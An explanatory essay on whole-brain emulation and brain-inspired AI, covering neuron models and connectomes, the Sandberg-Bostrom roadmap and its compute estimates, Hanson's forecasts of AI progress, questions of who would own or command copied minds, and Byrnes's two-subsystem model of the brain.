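# Whole-brain emulation and brain-inspired AI: whether they lead to advanced AI, and who would hold power

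## What it means to copy a brain or to learn from one

Whole-brain emulation is software that reproduces a brain's behaviour by reproducing, at a chosen level of detail, the internal workings that cause it. Nobody has emulated a human brain. A successful emulation would be a mind running on a computer, with the abilities and perhaps the memories of the person whose brain was copied, so emulation is a possible route to advanced artificial intelligence. Developers of brain-inspired AI base its learning rules, architecture or hardware on what they know about brains, but don't copy any particular brain. Engineered AI is the alternative to both, which developers design and train without copying a brain. Today's large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, are an example.

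People disagree about whether copying a brain or learning from one leads to advanced AI, and whether either route could get there before engineered AI does. They also disagree about who would hold power if one did.

### Neurons, synapses, spikes and plasticity

Brains process information mainly through neurons, cells that specialise in electrical signalling. A human brain has about 86 billion of them, according to the field survey *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). About 69 billion are in the cerebellum, which takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume, and about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex. Each neuron receives signals on branches called dendrites and sends its own along a fibre called an axon. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide, and the longest run from the cortex to the lower spine.

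An axon passes its signal to another neuron at a synapse, a contact a few hundred nanometres wide. The sending cell releases chemicals into a gap of 20 to 30 nanometres, and these make the receiving cell more or less likely to send its own signal. Estimates of the number of synapses in a human brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The signal is a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second. In the 1920s the English physiologist Edgar Adrian recorded spikes from a single sensory nerve fibre and found that a stronger stimulus makes them more frequent. Neurons in the human cortex typically fire between 0.5 and 4 spikes a second at rest, and more when active. Slower chemical signals, including neuromodulators such as dopamine and hundreds of small proteins called neuropeptides, also change how neurons respond over seconds, hours or longer.

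Brains also change physically with experience. Synapses form, disappear, strengthen and weaken, and neurons change their own properties. Neuroscientists call this plasticity, and learning and memory depend on it.

To put any of this into a computer, researchers need a neuron model, the equations that say how a neuron responds to its inputs. A common simple one, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, has a single equation for the voltage V across the cell's membrane:

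τ · dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R · I

Incoming current I raises the voltage V, and leakage pulls it back towards its resting value V_rest. R is the membrane's resistance, and τ sets how fast the charge leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the program registers a spike, passes it on to the connected neurons and resets V. This model is called a "point neuron" because it treats the cell as a point with no shape. More detailed models divide the cell into compartments, or simulate the ion channels, the molecular gates in the membrane that produce the electrical signal.

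Researchers still disagree about how much the simple version leaves out. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* contrasts real neurons, each with its own configuration of ion channels and so, in principle, its own behaviour, with models in which every neuron adds up weighted inputs in the same way.

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the first in 1986, for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. A connectome shows which neurons can influence which others, but not the values of τ, R or the firing threshold for any of them. These missing values account for much of the difficulty of emulation.

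### Emulation against simulation

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish "emulation" from "simulation", which people often use as synonyms. Their distinction comes from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but does not necessarily reproduce the workings that cause them. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causes, at a chosen level of biological detail.

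A large language model trained on somebody's diary learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely generate a plausible but invented answer. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory from the same trace that the diarist would use, or report that there is none. The diary holds far less information than anyone would need to work out the state of the diarist's brain.

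This argument is about what information the training data contains, so it does not weaken as language models improve. A stronger model would imitate the diarist better and might learn to admit ignorance, but it could not recover a memory that left no trace in its training data. The argument also does not imply that simulations are less useful or less intelligent. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping wings.

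Whether a model counts as an emulation depends on the chosen level of detail. A network of point neurons with a real animal's wiring may emulate the brain at the level of cells and spikes while leaving out ion channels. Only experiments can show whether that level is fine enough to preserve a particular reflex, skill or personality.

Usage in the field is also inconsistent. Schons denies in that essay that language models are brain simulators, but calls them very successful ones in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* drops the causal requirement and defines a whole-brain emulation as a program that behaves "truly as a human", even over long timescales. A program that learned to imitate one person flawlessly from recordings of her speech could pass that behavioural test, but it would still be a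 simulation under the causal definition.

### The floor for calling something an emulation

A definition in terms of causes needs some minimum, or any crude network could claim the name. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies their survey, set out five requirements for what they call a "minimal brain emulation":

- It covers approximately all of the brain's neurons.
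- An accurate connectome, down to individual synapses, constrains its wiring.
- It represents a diversity of cell types.
- It models each neuron in at least as much detail as a point neuron.
- It runs at the timescale of spikes, which means milliseconds.

The survey and the website use different thresholds for a "whole brain". The survey's threshold is 90% of the neurons, and the website's is 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume.

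The five requirements for a minimal brain emulation do not include plasticity, neuromodulators or a body. A program could therefore qualify even if its connections stayed as they were at the moment of the scan and it could not learn anything. It could also be badly wrong, because meeting the requirements only makes a model a candidate. Faithfulness, which is measured separately, is how closely the model's predictions match the living brain.

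Schons, who co-wrote the survey, has a longer list of requirements for what he calls a "biologically faithful" emulation. It adds the growth and pruning of connections, neurons with several compartments, cells other than neurons, interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body. He concedes that no official definition exists. Emulated people would have to learn and remember in order to hold jobs or run governments, and the minimal list does not require either ability.

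### Recording, mapping and modelling

Building an emulation takes three capabilities, and each supplies something that the others cannot.

Researchers have to record activity in a living brain. They either insert electrodes, which detect individual spikes but sample few cells, or engineer neurons to glow when active and film them through a microscope, which covers far more cells but usually blurs the spikes together. They use some of the recordings to set the unknown values in the neuron models and reserve others for testing the finished emulation.

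Observing neural activity is often not enough to determine a model's settings, because many different settings can produce the same activity. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore stress perturbation, in which experimenters switch chosen neurons on or off and see how the rest respond. The main tool is optogenetics, which makes neurons sensitive to light. It requires genetic engineering, and researchers cannot currently use it to target individual cells in a living human brain. They record from single human neurons only in clinical settings such as brain surgery, where one probe has recorded about a hundred cells at once. Anyone building a human emulation would probably have to infer most of its neurons' behaviour from their structure.

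Mapping that structure destroys the brain because the parts are so small. To follow the thinnest axons and pick out synapses, researchers want images in which each point represents a cube 10 to 20 nanometres on a side. Ordinary light microscopes blur anything finer than about 250 nanometres. Scanners that work on living heads are far coarser. The neuron densities in one human-scale model came from magnetic resonance images with points 3 millimetres across, 300,000 times as wide as a 10-nanometre point. Electron microscopes can resolve the detail, but the standard method needs slices a few tens of nanometres thick. So technicians fix the dead brain with chemicals, remove it, slice it and image every slice. Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron from one slice to the next, and people correct its mistakes.

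Newer methods change the cost of scanning a brain. Expansion microscopy swells fixed tissue until light microscopes can resolve synapses, and it can label particular molecules that electron microscopy mostly misses. X-ray microscopy can image thicker pieces of tissue. The original brain does not survive any of these methods, so any recordings needed from it have to be made before the scan.

A model combines the connectome, which determines which neurons connect, with the recordings, which help set how each neuron behaves. Researchers can then compare the model's activity with recordings they didn't use to build it. They can also give it a simulated or robotic body, so that light, sound or touch drives its sensory neurons and its motor neurons produce movement. If the model animal turns left where the real one turns right, either some data are missing or an equation is wrong.

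### From loose inspiration to a copy of one person

Projects range from language models to copied human minds, and the press often describes very different ones in the same words. A language model's "neural network" takes its name and a very abstract idea of connected units from the brain, but Schons says that such networks have little in common with brain tissue.

Neuromorphic chips, which imitate features of neurons, take more from biology. *Duplicating the Brain* cites an analogue circuit that Mahowald and Douglas presented in 1991. Given an input current, it produced the same pattern of spikes as a neuron from the cortex. The circuit reproduces the behaviour of a kind of cell but does not copy any individual's wiring, so it belongs with brain-inspired engineering.

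A partial emulation reproduces only some of a brain's workings. In 2020, Billeh and colleagues built one of a piece of mouse visual cortex, with about 52,000 neurons. They had no complete wiring diagram, so they inferred the connections from many datasets and tuned the model until its firing resembled that of living mice. The result describes a typical patch of mouse cortex, not one from any particular mouse.

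A whole-brain model of a small animal can start from a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons. In 2024 Shiu and colleagues used one to model more than 127,000 neurons of the adult fruit fly, and reproduced parts of its feeding and grooming circuits. A connectome can also combine data from more than one animal, as White and Brenner's map of the worm did.

A model's size is a poor guide to where it falls on this range. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, that researchers ran on about 14,000 graphics processors. Its wiring came from brain scans too coarse to show individual cells or synapses, so it fails the connectome requirement for a minimal emulation. The far smaller fly model comes much closer to meeting that requirement.

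The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*, which summarises a 2026 review led by Ruohan Zhang, describes a "digital twin brain" as a model built from one specific person's data and kept up to date with new measurements. The person must be alive to provide those measurements, whereas an emulation built from a destructive scan begins after the original brain has been destroyed and can learn only from its own experience.

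The emulated person, a human emulation regarded as a person, is at the far end. (Older texts say "upload" or "em".) None exists. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) lists the ion concentrations, receptor densities and chemical modifications of proteins that characterise a brain's state, which gives some idea of how much a copy might have to capture. Its title suggests that testing what the emulation can do is one way to decide what may be left out. An emulated person is software, so whoever holds the file can duplicate it. All the copies made from one emulated person form a clan.

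### Three questions about power

Emulation is a political matter as well as a scientific one because emulated brains can be duplicated. Suppose a hospital scans the brain of an engineer who has just died. A cloud company runs ten thousand copies of her, and a government hires them to design weapons. Who has gained power depends on three things that are easy to confuse.

Who holds power would depend partly on who owns the machines. An emulated person needs a computer to think, and its owner could slow her down, charge her rent or switch her off. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale emulation would need around 10 billion billion FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second, a measure of computing speed) and one to three petabytes of memory. If that is right, few could afford to run even one. Ownership matters in the same way for brain-inspired and engineered AI, and a design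 that needed much less computing would allow more people to own the machines that run it.

Another question is whose mind is copied. Ten thousand copies of the engineer all have her skills, loyalties and blind spots, rather than someone else's. This question arises only for emulation, because brain-inspired AI is not a copy of any one person.

The last question is who commands the copies. It might be the company, the government, the engineer's heirs or the copies themselves, depending on the law, the contract she signed and whether a copy can refuse an order. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* considers the possibility that nobody but the copies themselves would command them. It argues that an uploaded human who could think fast and modify herself would be very powerful and disconnected from humanity. Brain-inspired AI also raises the question of who commands it,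 but there is no human original who might have had rights in the matter.

The answers can point to different people, and each bears on elite dominance, which means lasting control of wealth, force or political decisions by a small group. A company that leads its market for three years does not have it. Elite dominance continues when one small ruling group replaces another. Clans make the definition harder to apply. If ten thousand copies of one engineer came to run a country, we could count ten thousand rulers or, since they all came from the same person, just one. Which count matters would depend on how different the copies had become and whether they still acted together.

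## The case for copying a brain without understanding it

Questions about who would own or command emulated people matter only if somebody can make one. The best-known argument that this is possible came out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) wrote it up as a roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, which lists the assumptions that experiments might overturn. Its central idea is that engineers can copy something intelligent without having to explain intelligence.

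As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs like this:

1. Brains produce intelligent behaviour by physical processes.
2. A computer can compute those processes, or at least every part of them that affects behaviour.
3. Somewhere between single atoms and the whole brain there is a level of detail below which the finer workings stop making a functional difference.
4. Researchers can find out which parts a brain has at that level, how they connect, and how each part responds to the others.
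5. Somebody can build a computer large enough to run the result.

Therefore a computer could do what a particular human brain does, even if nobody can explain how that brain does it.

Whole-brain emulation requires a database of the brain's parts and local rules for updating them from moment to moment. For example, rhythmic firing across many neurons may bind separate features into one concept. Unlike someone designing a mind from scratch, someone copying a brain would not need to know whether this hypothesis is true, because if the rhythms matter and the model neurons behave correctly, the rhythms will appear in the model too.

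Copying a brain still requires some understanding of it, and Sandberg and Bostrom don't claim otherwise. Researchers need some theory to decide which data to collect, and they need to know something about perception or memory to test whether the copy has them. But they don't need a theory of how the whole brain produces intelligence.

The case depends mainly on the claim that the brain's finer workings stop mattering at some level, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Physicists can predict how a laser's light builds up without following each atom, and programmers can emulate an old computer by tracking its bits and ignoring the currents in its circuits. But nobody can predict the large movements of a turbulent fluid without simulating the small ones, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if brains are like turbulence. They also cite an experiment in which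 Houweling and Brecht influenced an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating individual neurons. That result counts against modeling neurons in bulk, but it doesn't show that emulation requires modeling individual molecules.

### The levels and their dates

The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail for an emulation. Level 1 is a program that represents thoughts directly, as early AI programs did, and level 11 tracks quantum states. For most levels, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing needed to run a human brain in real time and the first year in which $1 million would buy it. They gave two dates because the price of the same computing was falling tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers.

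| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Year, ordinary computers | Year, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4 | Spiking neurons and the changing state of synapses | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Electrophysiology: ion channels, currents and voltages along each neuron | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | The above, plus concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
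| 7 | The above, plus proteins and gene expression | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 |
| 8 | The above, plus the states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 |
| 9 | The above, plus where in the cell the complexes are | 10³⁰ | 2119 | 2063 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

The consensus in an informal poll at the workshop was that levels 4 to 6 would suffice. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought that the first emulations might need parts of levels 8 and 9, and that engineers could drop back to levels 4 and 5 once they knew what they could leave out. The group was small and sympathetic, and the roadmap names thirteen participants. Even their consensus leaves much uncertainty about timing, because level 6 needs ten million times as much computing as level 4, a gap of 25 years on the faster trend and 45 on the slower one.

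The roadmap's supercomputer column seems to contain an error. It lists 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as costing $1 million in 2008, but the machine that had just reached that speed, Roadrunner at Los Alamos, cost about $100 million according to the roadmap's appendix. Using the appendix's price makes every date in the column about seven years later, and the date for level 4 moves from 2019 to 2026.

Hardware has since followed the slower trend more closely. In 2022 Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee that cost about $600 million, became the first on the public rankings to pass 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. For that much money the ordinary-computer trend gives 2024. The supercomputer trend gives 2009, or 2016 with the price corrected. (The more recent estimate by Zanichelli and colleagues, 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for a human emulation, lies between levels 4 and 5.)

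These dates covered only computing hardware. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulation "should be possible before mid-century", with simple mammals one to two decades earlier. They thought that computing power and funding for large scanning facilities were most likely to hold it back, and they saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate at the time. Eighteen years later the Allen Institute, a Seattle research organisation that took part in the 2025 survey, reported an estimate of three to eight more years for a full fruit fly or zebrafish emulation and a few decades for a human one. It also warned that even with far more computing power, scientists would still have to infer what some neurons do. The estimated date for human emulation has therefore hardly come closer, and a lack of data about neurons now seems to be at least as much of an obstacle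 as a lack of hardware.

How suddenly emulation might arrive depends on which obstacle is overcome last. Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that if it is computing power, people will see emulated insects, then mice, then monkeys, and have time to prepare. If it is image interpretation or the neuron models, cheap and powerful computers will already exist, and a breakthrough could take researchers from simple animals to humans quickly.

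### Moving the software instead of rewriting it

The economist Robin Hanson had already made the argument in terms of software in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). A company that wants to move a useful program from an old machine to a new one can have its programmers write a new version from scratch, which requires knowing what the program does and how. Or they can port it by getting the new machine to run the old code, which requires understanding the language the code is in but not the program itself.

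Hanson compared AI research to writing a new version of a program, and emulation to porting the existing one. The brain's "language" is the way synapses, cells or small clusters of cells change state in response to their neighbours. He thought a good enough model of these units must exist, though it might be hard to find. His reasons were that ordinary physics is finite and local, and that brains keep working through small disturbances, so a slightly inexact copy should work too.

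The comparison with porting an old program makes emulation look easier than it is in one respect. A programmer usually has the complete file and a manual for the machine. Neuroscientists get only an incomplete record from a brain scan, and they must work out by experiment how neurons operate. Emulation therefore requires a very good theory of neurons, even though it doesn't require a theory of intelligence.

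Hanson also claimed that porting the brain's software would probably succeed before rewriting it did. When the roadmap came out, he wrote on the blog Overcoming Bias that emulation was "the most likely route to artificial intelligence". He based this on how slowly he thought the rewriting was going.

### Five to ten per cent in twenty years

Hanson, an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, went back to a conference in his old field, probabilistic reasoning, in 2012 and tried to judge its progress. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that the field had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, and that progress had not sped up. The most impressive demonstration he saw was a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences as true and 7.9% as describing something salient in the video.

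By simple extrapolation, a field that covers 10% of the distance in twenty years needs 200 years for all of it, so 180 remain. At 5%, it needs 400 years, so 380 remain. Hanson concluded that AI had at least a century to go at that rate. In a later talk about *The Age of Em*, his book on emulation, he estimated the remaining time at two to four centuries and offered porting the brain's software as a plausible alternative.

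Hanson kept asking other experienced researchers, and their answers varied widely. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for analogical reasoning, Claire Cardie said 20% for natural language processing, and Aaron Dollar said less than 1% for robotic grasping. Boi Faltings said that constraint satisfaction, a kind of rule-based puzzle-solving, had passed human level before the twenty years began. In *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, Grace (2015) noted that researchers asked directly for a date in surveys gave answers of thirty or forty years. She wondered whether Hanson's small sample happened to include slow subfields or people who were hard to impress.

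A later comparison suggests another explanation. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolated about fifteen of Hanson's answers to a median date of 2392 for human-level AI. The same calculation gave 2056 for 107 machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016, 2162 for the eight of them with at least twenty years in their subfield, and 2044 for those with less than ten years. The veterans may have been averaging a recent burst of progress with many slow years before it. Two-thirds of the 2016 respondents said that their subfield was accelerating. So did some of Hanson's own later respondents, including Henry Kautz, who in 2016 reported a noticeable acceleration in language over the previous five years. But in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that the AI boom of the time didn't look different from earlier ones.

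The progress of 2025 and 2026 has made Hanson's estimate very hard to defend. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over eighteen months. Superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events), AI experts and the general public had all underestimated progress. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. Mowshowitz (2026), in the weekly newsletter *AI #196*, reports that the AI model Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859. If that proof stands, a field that Hanson expected to need centuries has already produced a system that can contribute to mathematics at the highest level.

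Skilled forecasters still disagree about when advanced AI will arrive, but their estimates differ by years. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027, and Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040. By contrast, Hanson's figures of 5 to 10% put human-level AI between 2192 and 2392. Even robotics, one of the slowest fields in Hanson's survey, has advanced, and Erdil expects AI systems in 2027 to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

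Machines still don't match people at everything, so Hanson's forecast isn't settled. But he extrapolated a constant rate of progress in AI, and the rate wasn't constant. This removes the main support for the claim that a copied brain would come first, which depended on AI being slow, but it doesn't affect the claim that a brain can be copied. Bradley and Saad (2025), who take emulation seriously enough to write about its ethics, say in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that fine-grained human emulations may not be feasible "for decades, if ever".

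### Whether a computer could do what a brain does

Some people doubt that any computer could reproduce what a brain does. If they are right, the argument fails, because the copy would behave differently from the original or wouldn't work at all.

A common version of this doubt is that brains are analogue while computers are digital, so a computer has to round each voltage it stores. With M bits, the ratio of signal to rounding noise is about 20 · log₁₀(2ᴹ) decibels, or roughly 6 decibels per bit, so 16 bits bring the error down to about one part in 65,000. Brains are much noisier than that. Sandberg and Bostrom cite electrical recordings in which the signal fluctuates by millivolts over background noise of tens of microvolts, about one part in a hundred. A brain could use finer differences only if they survived that noise.

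Another doubt is that the brain may rely on quantum effects that an ordinary computer could not practically simulate, as Roger Penrose, Stuart Hameroff and others have proposed. The usual reply is Max Tegmark's calculation that the relevant quantum states in a brain would last at most 10⁻¹³ seconds, about ten billion times too short to affect neurons, which work in thousandths of a second. Supporters answer that something may protect the states for longer. Sandberg and Bostrom found no evidence for this and rated it very unlikely that an emulation would need quantum computing. If it did, the methods in their roadmap would fail, and engineers would need a quantum computer and a new way of scanning.

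Randomness and chaos are less serious problems. If brains need noise, a program can generate it. Chaos means that tiny differences grow until two systems that started almost alike behave differently, and it can occur in a network of only three neurons. An emulation would drift away from what the original would have done. But the original would also have acted differently with slightly different noise, so a faithful copy only has to do something that the person might have done.

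A scan of a dead brain records its structure but not the activity that was going on in it. A copy might therefore forget the period just before the scan, but the rest of the person seems to be in the structure. Some people have nearly drowned in icy water, lost all brain activity for a time, and recovered as themselves.

I find none of these objections to computability strong, but meeting them establishes less than it may seem to.

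A process can be computable and still need more computing power than anyone could ever obtain, and knowing that a neuron is computable doesn't reveal which equations describe it. Researchers still don't know how much detail matters or whether they can measure it.

### Whether the copy would feel anything

Someone can accept all of this and still deny that the computer would be conscious. They might argue that a simulated brain feels nothing, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet.

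Even if they are right that an emulation would have no inner life, it would still give the same answers as the original brain to the same questions, because its parts would pass the same signals in the same order. It would still design the bridge or argue the case in court. Hanson points out that the copy must act as if it feels, since it must act like the original brain. Lacking an inner life would therefore not make an emulated engineer less employable or an emulated general less dangerous.

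Sandberg and Bostrom make the same separation in their measures of success. An emulation might reproduce the general activity of a brain, such as sleep and waking, or the full range of human behaviour and learning, or the memories and skills of one individual. It might do well enough to hold a human job. They argue that none of these achievements depends on a strong metaphysical assumption. They need to assume that the same mental state can occur in different physical materials only when they ask whether the emulation has subjective experience. Whether the copy would be the same person as the original is a separate question, which also doesn't affect what the copy can do.

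Doubts about whether an emulation would be conscious are also doubts about its capability only if consciousness affects behaviour in a way that no computer can reproduce. That is a claim about what computers can compute, and it implies that emulations will fail in ways people can observe. If emulations would behave the same whether or not they were conscious, doubts about their consciousness do not weaken the argument for advanced AI. They do affect what people would owe to the copies, and perhaps how many people would volunteer for a scan.

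### General from the first day, and what might lie beyond

A successful copy of an adult's brain would not need an education. If it kept a contract lawyer's memories and skills, it would know contract law. It could also cook from a recipe, comfort a friend and learn Portuguese, as far as its body allowed. Nobody would have to program or train these abilities one at a time, so emulation, if it works, gives general AI at once. Hanson thought that early uploads could earn a living by writing novels or doing mathematics, even with crude artificial eyes and fingers.

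"The first day" means the first day the copy works properly, which could come long after the first attempt. Hanson expected versions that weren't quite good enough to go mad or attempt suicide, for instance because the model got the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong. Even a good copy might have trouble controlling its body. Some learned control of movement lies in the spinal cord, and Sandberg and Bostrom note that an emulation attached to a generic cord might spend months of its own time almost paralysed while it adapted.

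A working copy would start at human level. One way to exceed that is to run the same model on a faster computer, so that it does a year's thinking in a month. In 1994 Hanson imagined uploads in bodies 7 millimetres tall, moving and thinking about 260 times as fast as we do. He assumed that a brain needs 10¹⁵ instructions a second, a thousandth of the roadmap's later figure for spiking neurons, and that engineers could build computers out of molecular machinery. A faster copy needs more hardware, and its computers must be close together. Sandberg and Bostrom calculate that even at normal speed, signals travelling at the speed of light would arrive late if the processors were more than 300 kilometres apart.

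Copying is another way. Hanson describes training one emulation for a job and then making a million copies of it. No copy is cleverer than the original, but a million experts who never had to be trained separately could do things that no human organisation can, at least where the work can be divided into parts. Bradley and Saad imagine an emulation called Emma who splits a research problem into pieces and gives each one to a short-lived copy of herself.

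An emulated mind can be sped up or copied without anyone understanding it. But modifying it seems to require understanding, because people who can't explain how a brain produces intelligence don't know what to change to get more of it. Hanson himself concluded in 1994 that with a limited understanding of the brain, humans would stay much the same inside, with the same motives and cognitive abilities, whatever they added on the outside.

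Trial and error might get around this. In Bradley and Saad's story, the company that owns Emma adjusts her neural parameters, tests her, erases her memory and tries again, restoring an earlier state whenever she works better that way. The company needs saved copies, fast computers and a way to score the results, but not a theory of her mind. The story is an illustration, not a forecast, but it gives a sense of how much searching the method might take. Emma goes through about ten million years of her own time, in just under two years of the company's, before she is ready for even limited use.

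## The case for building AI on the brain's principles

A company that improves an emulated mind by trial and error may never find out why a change helped. Researchers in brain-inspired AI want that kind of understanding, but they don't need to copy a brain. They hope to work out how brains learn, write it down as an algorithm, and use it to train a new mind.

A rough calculation suggests why this might be possible. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possible values, so it holds at most 6 billion bits, or about 750 megabytes. A brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, and recording just one bit for each would take 12.5 terabytes, more than 16,000 times as much. The genome must therefore encode much shorter rules for growing a brain and changing it with experience, because it is too small to list the connections. Someone who knew those rules could write them in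 less than a gigabyte and then educate the system they produced, instead of copying terabytes of detail from an existing brain as emulation requires.

The brain's rules can be short and still be hard to find. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce them, and they work only inside living cells, which have their own machinery. The case for building AI on them therefore depends partly on how often researchers have learned something useful from the brain before.

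### Three ideas and where they came from

In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) name convolutional networks and reinforcement learning as key advances that neuroscience inspired. The history supports this claim for convolutional networks but is more complicated for reinforcement learning.

Convolutional networks are the programs that made computers good at recognising images. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells fired when an edge at a particular angle appeared in one place, and others fired when it appeared anywhere within a small region. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network that alternated layers of units modelled on these two kinds of cell. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a related network in 1989 to read handwritten postcodes. It slid the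 same small filter across the whole image, so once it learned a feature in one place, it could detect that feature anywhere.

Here engineers clearly borrowed from the brain, but only for part of the network's design. LeCun trained his network by backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Engineers did not get that method from recordings of neurons, and neuroscientists still argue about whether brains do anything similar. Artificial networks later informed neuroscience too. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained only to classify objects also predicted how neurons fire in a monkey's visual cortex.

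Reinforcement learning means learning from rewards. Its central method, temporal-difference learning, works by comparing successive predictions. The program keeps an estimate V(s) of the future reward it can expect in each situation s. After every step it calculates a prediction error δ:

δ = r + γ · V(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The program then adds α · δ to V(s), where α sets how fast it learns.

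Suppose that a light comes on at unpredictable moments and a drop of juice worth 1 always follows. Let γ be 1 and α be 0.5. On the first trial V(light) is 0, so the juice produces an error of 1 and V(light) rises to 0.5. On the second trial the light itself produces an error of 0.5, because things have suddenly got better than expected, and the juice produces only the remaining 0.5. The error goes on moving from the juice to the light:

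| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 |
| Juice withheld after that | 1 | −1 |

Wolfram Schultz recorded this pattern from dopamine neurons in monkeys. The cells fired at unexpected juice, then at the signal that predicted it, and briefly fell silent when the juice failed to come. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague explicitly matched the pattern to the algorithm in 1997. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had developed the algorithm in the 1980s from psychologists' theories of how animals learn to associate events, before researchers found it in the brain.

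The brain's influence on experience replay is less clear. In this method, a program stores its experiences and trains on them repeatedly in shuffled order. Long-Ji Lin introduced it in 1992 because learning by trial and error wastes experience if the program uses each episode only once. Two years later, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that cells in a rat's hippocampus that fired together while the rat explored did so again while it slept. DeepMind's researchers called replay biologically inspired when they used it in their Atari-playing program of 2015, but the engineering reason for using it came first and would have been enough.

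Convolutional networks are the only one of the three cases in which a discovery about neurons clearly came before the invention. The other two show that brains and successful programs sometimes arrive at the same solution, which gives some support to the view that general principles of learning exist. They are weaker evidence that studying brains is the fastest way to find those principles. Zador and colleagues themselves say that neuroscience's guidance to AI often rests on decades-old findings, and they blame a shortage of researchers trained in both fields. Another possible reason is that the most useful findings were simple and engineers have already used them.

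### Byrnes's two-part brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has gone beyond borrowing a few ideas from the brain and outlined a design for a general mind. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026, he divides the brain by whether each part has to learn its function.

Byrnes thinks that more than 90% of the brain by volume learns from scratch. This learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The genome supplies its learning algorithms, its large-scale layout and settings such as the speed of learning, but none of the content. The subsystem's outputs start as noise, much like those of an untrained neural network. Byrnes also thinks that the algorithm is largely the same across the cortex, so researchers would have one main method to discover rather than hundreds.

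The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem. It contains innate reactions that would be too dangerous for an animal to learn by trial and error. A mouse, for example, has a circuit that detects a dark blob expanding overhead, connected directly to another that makes it run. Byrnes compares such circuits to the dull parts of tax software, where a programmer has written a rule that filings from Texas need a certain form.

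The steering subsystem needs its own crude senses. The genome can't connect the mouse's escape reaction to the visual cortex, because the visual cortex learns from scratch, and nobody could say in advance which of its neurons will come to represent a hawk. For the same reason the steering subsystem has no access to ideas such as debt or soy sauce. The two parts therefore have to work together, in a loop that Byrnes illustrates with a slice of cake:

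1. The cortex produces a thought, such as a plan to order the cake.
2. Learned predictors examine the thought and forecast how the steering subsystem will react if the plan goes ahead, for instance with salivation or with a general verdict of "good".
3. The steering subsystem combines these forecasts with what its own senses report, such as hunger or nausea, and issues a verdict. The cortex keeps a thought with a good verdict, which can then control the muscles, and replaces a thought with a bad one.
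4. When the cake arrives, its taste reaches the steering subsystem directly. If the forecasts were too low, the steering subsystem sends back a correction and the predictors adjust.

The correction in the last step is close to the δ of temporal-difference learning, with the steering subsystem supplying the reward r. The genome mostly fixes the steering subsystem, so it trains the learning subsystem but is not trained by it. The learning subsystem reduces a complicated world to a short list of forecasts that the steering subsystem's fixed circuits can use. A squirrel and a human might run similar learning algorithms and still want different things, because the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the human's rewards social status.

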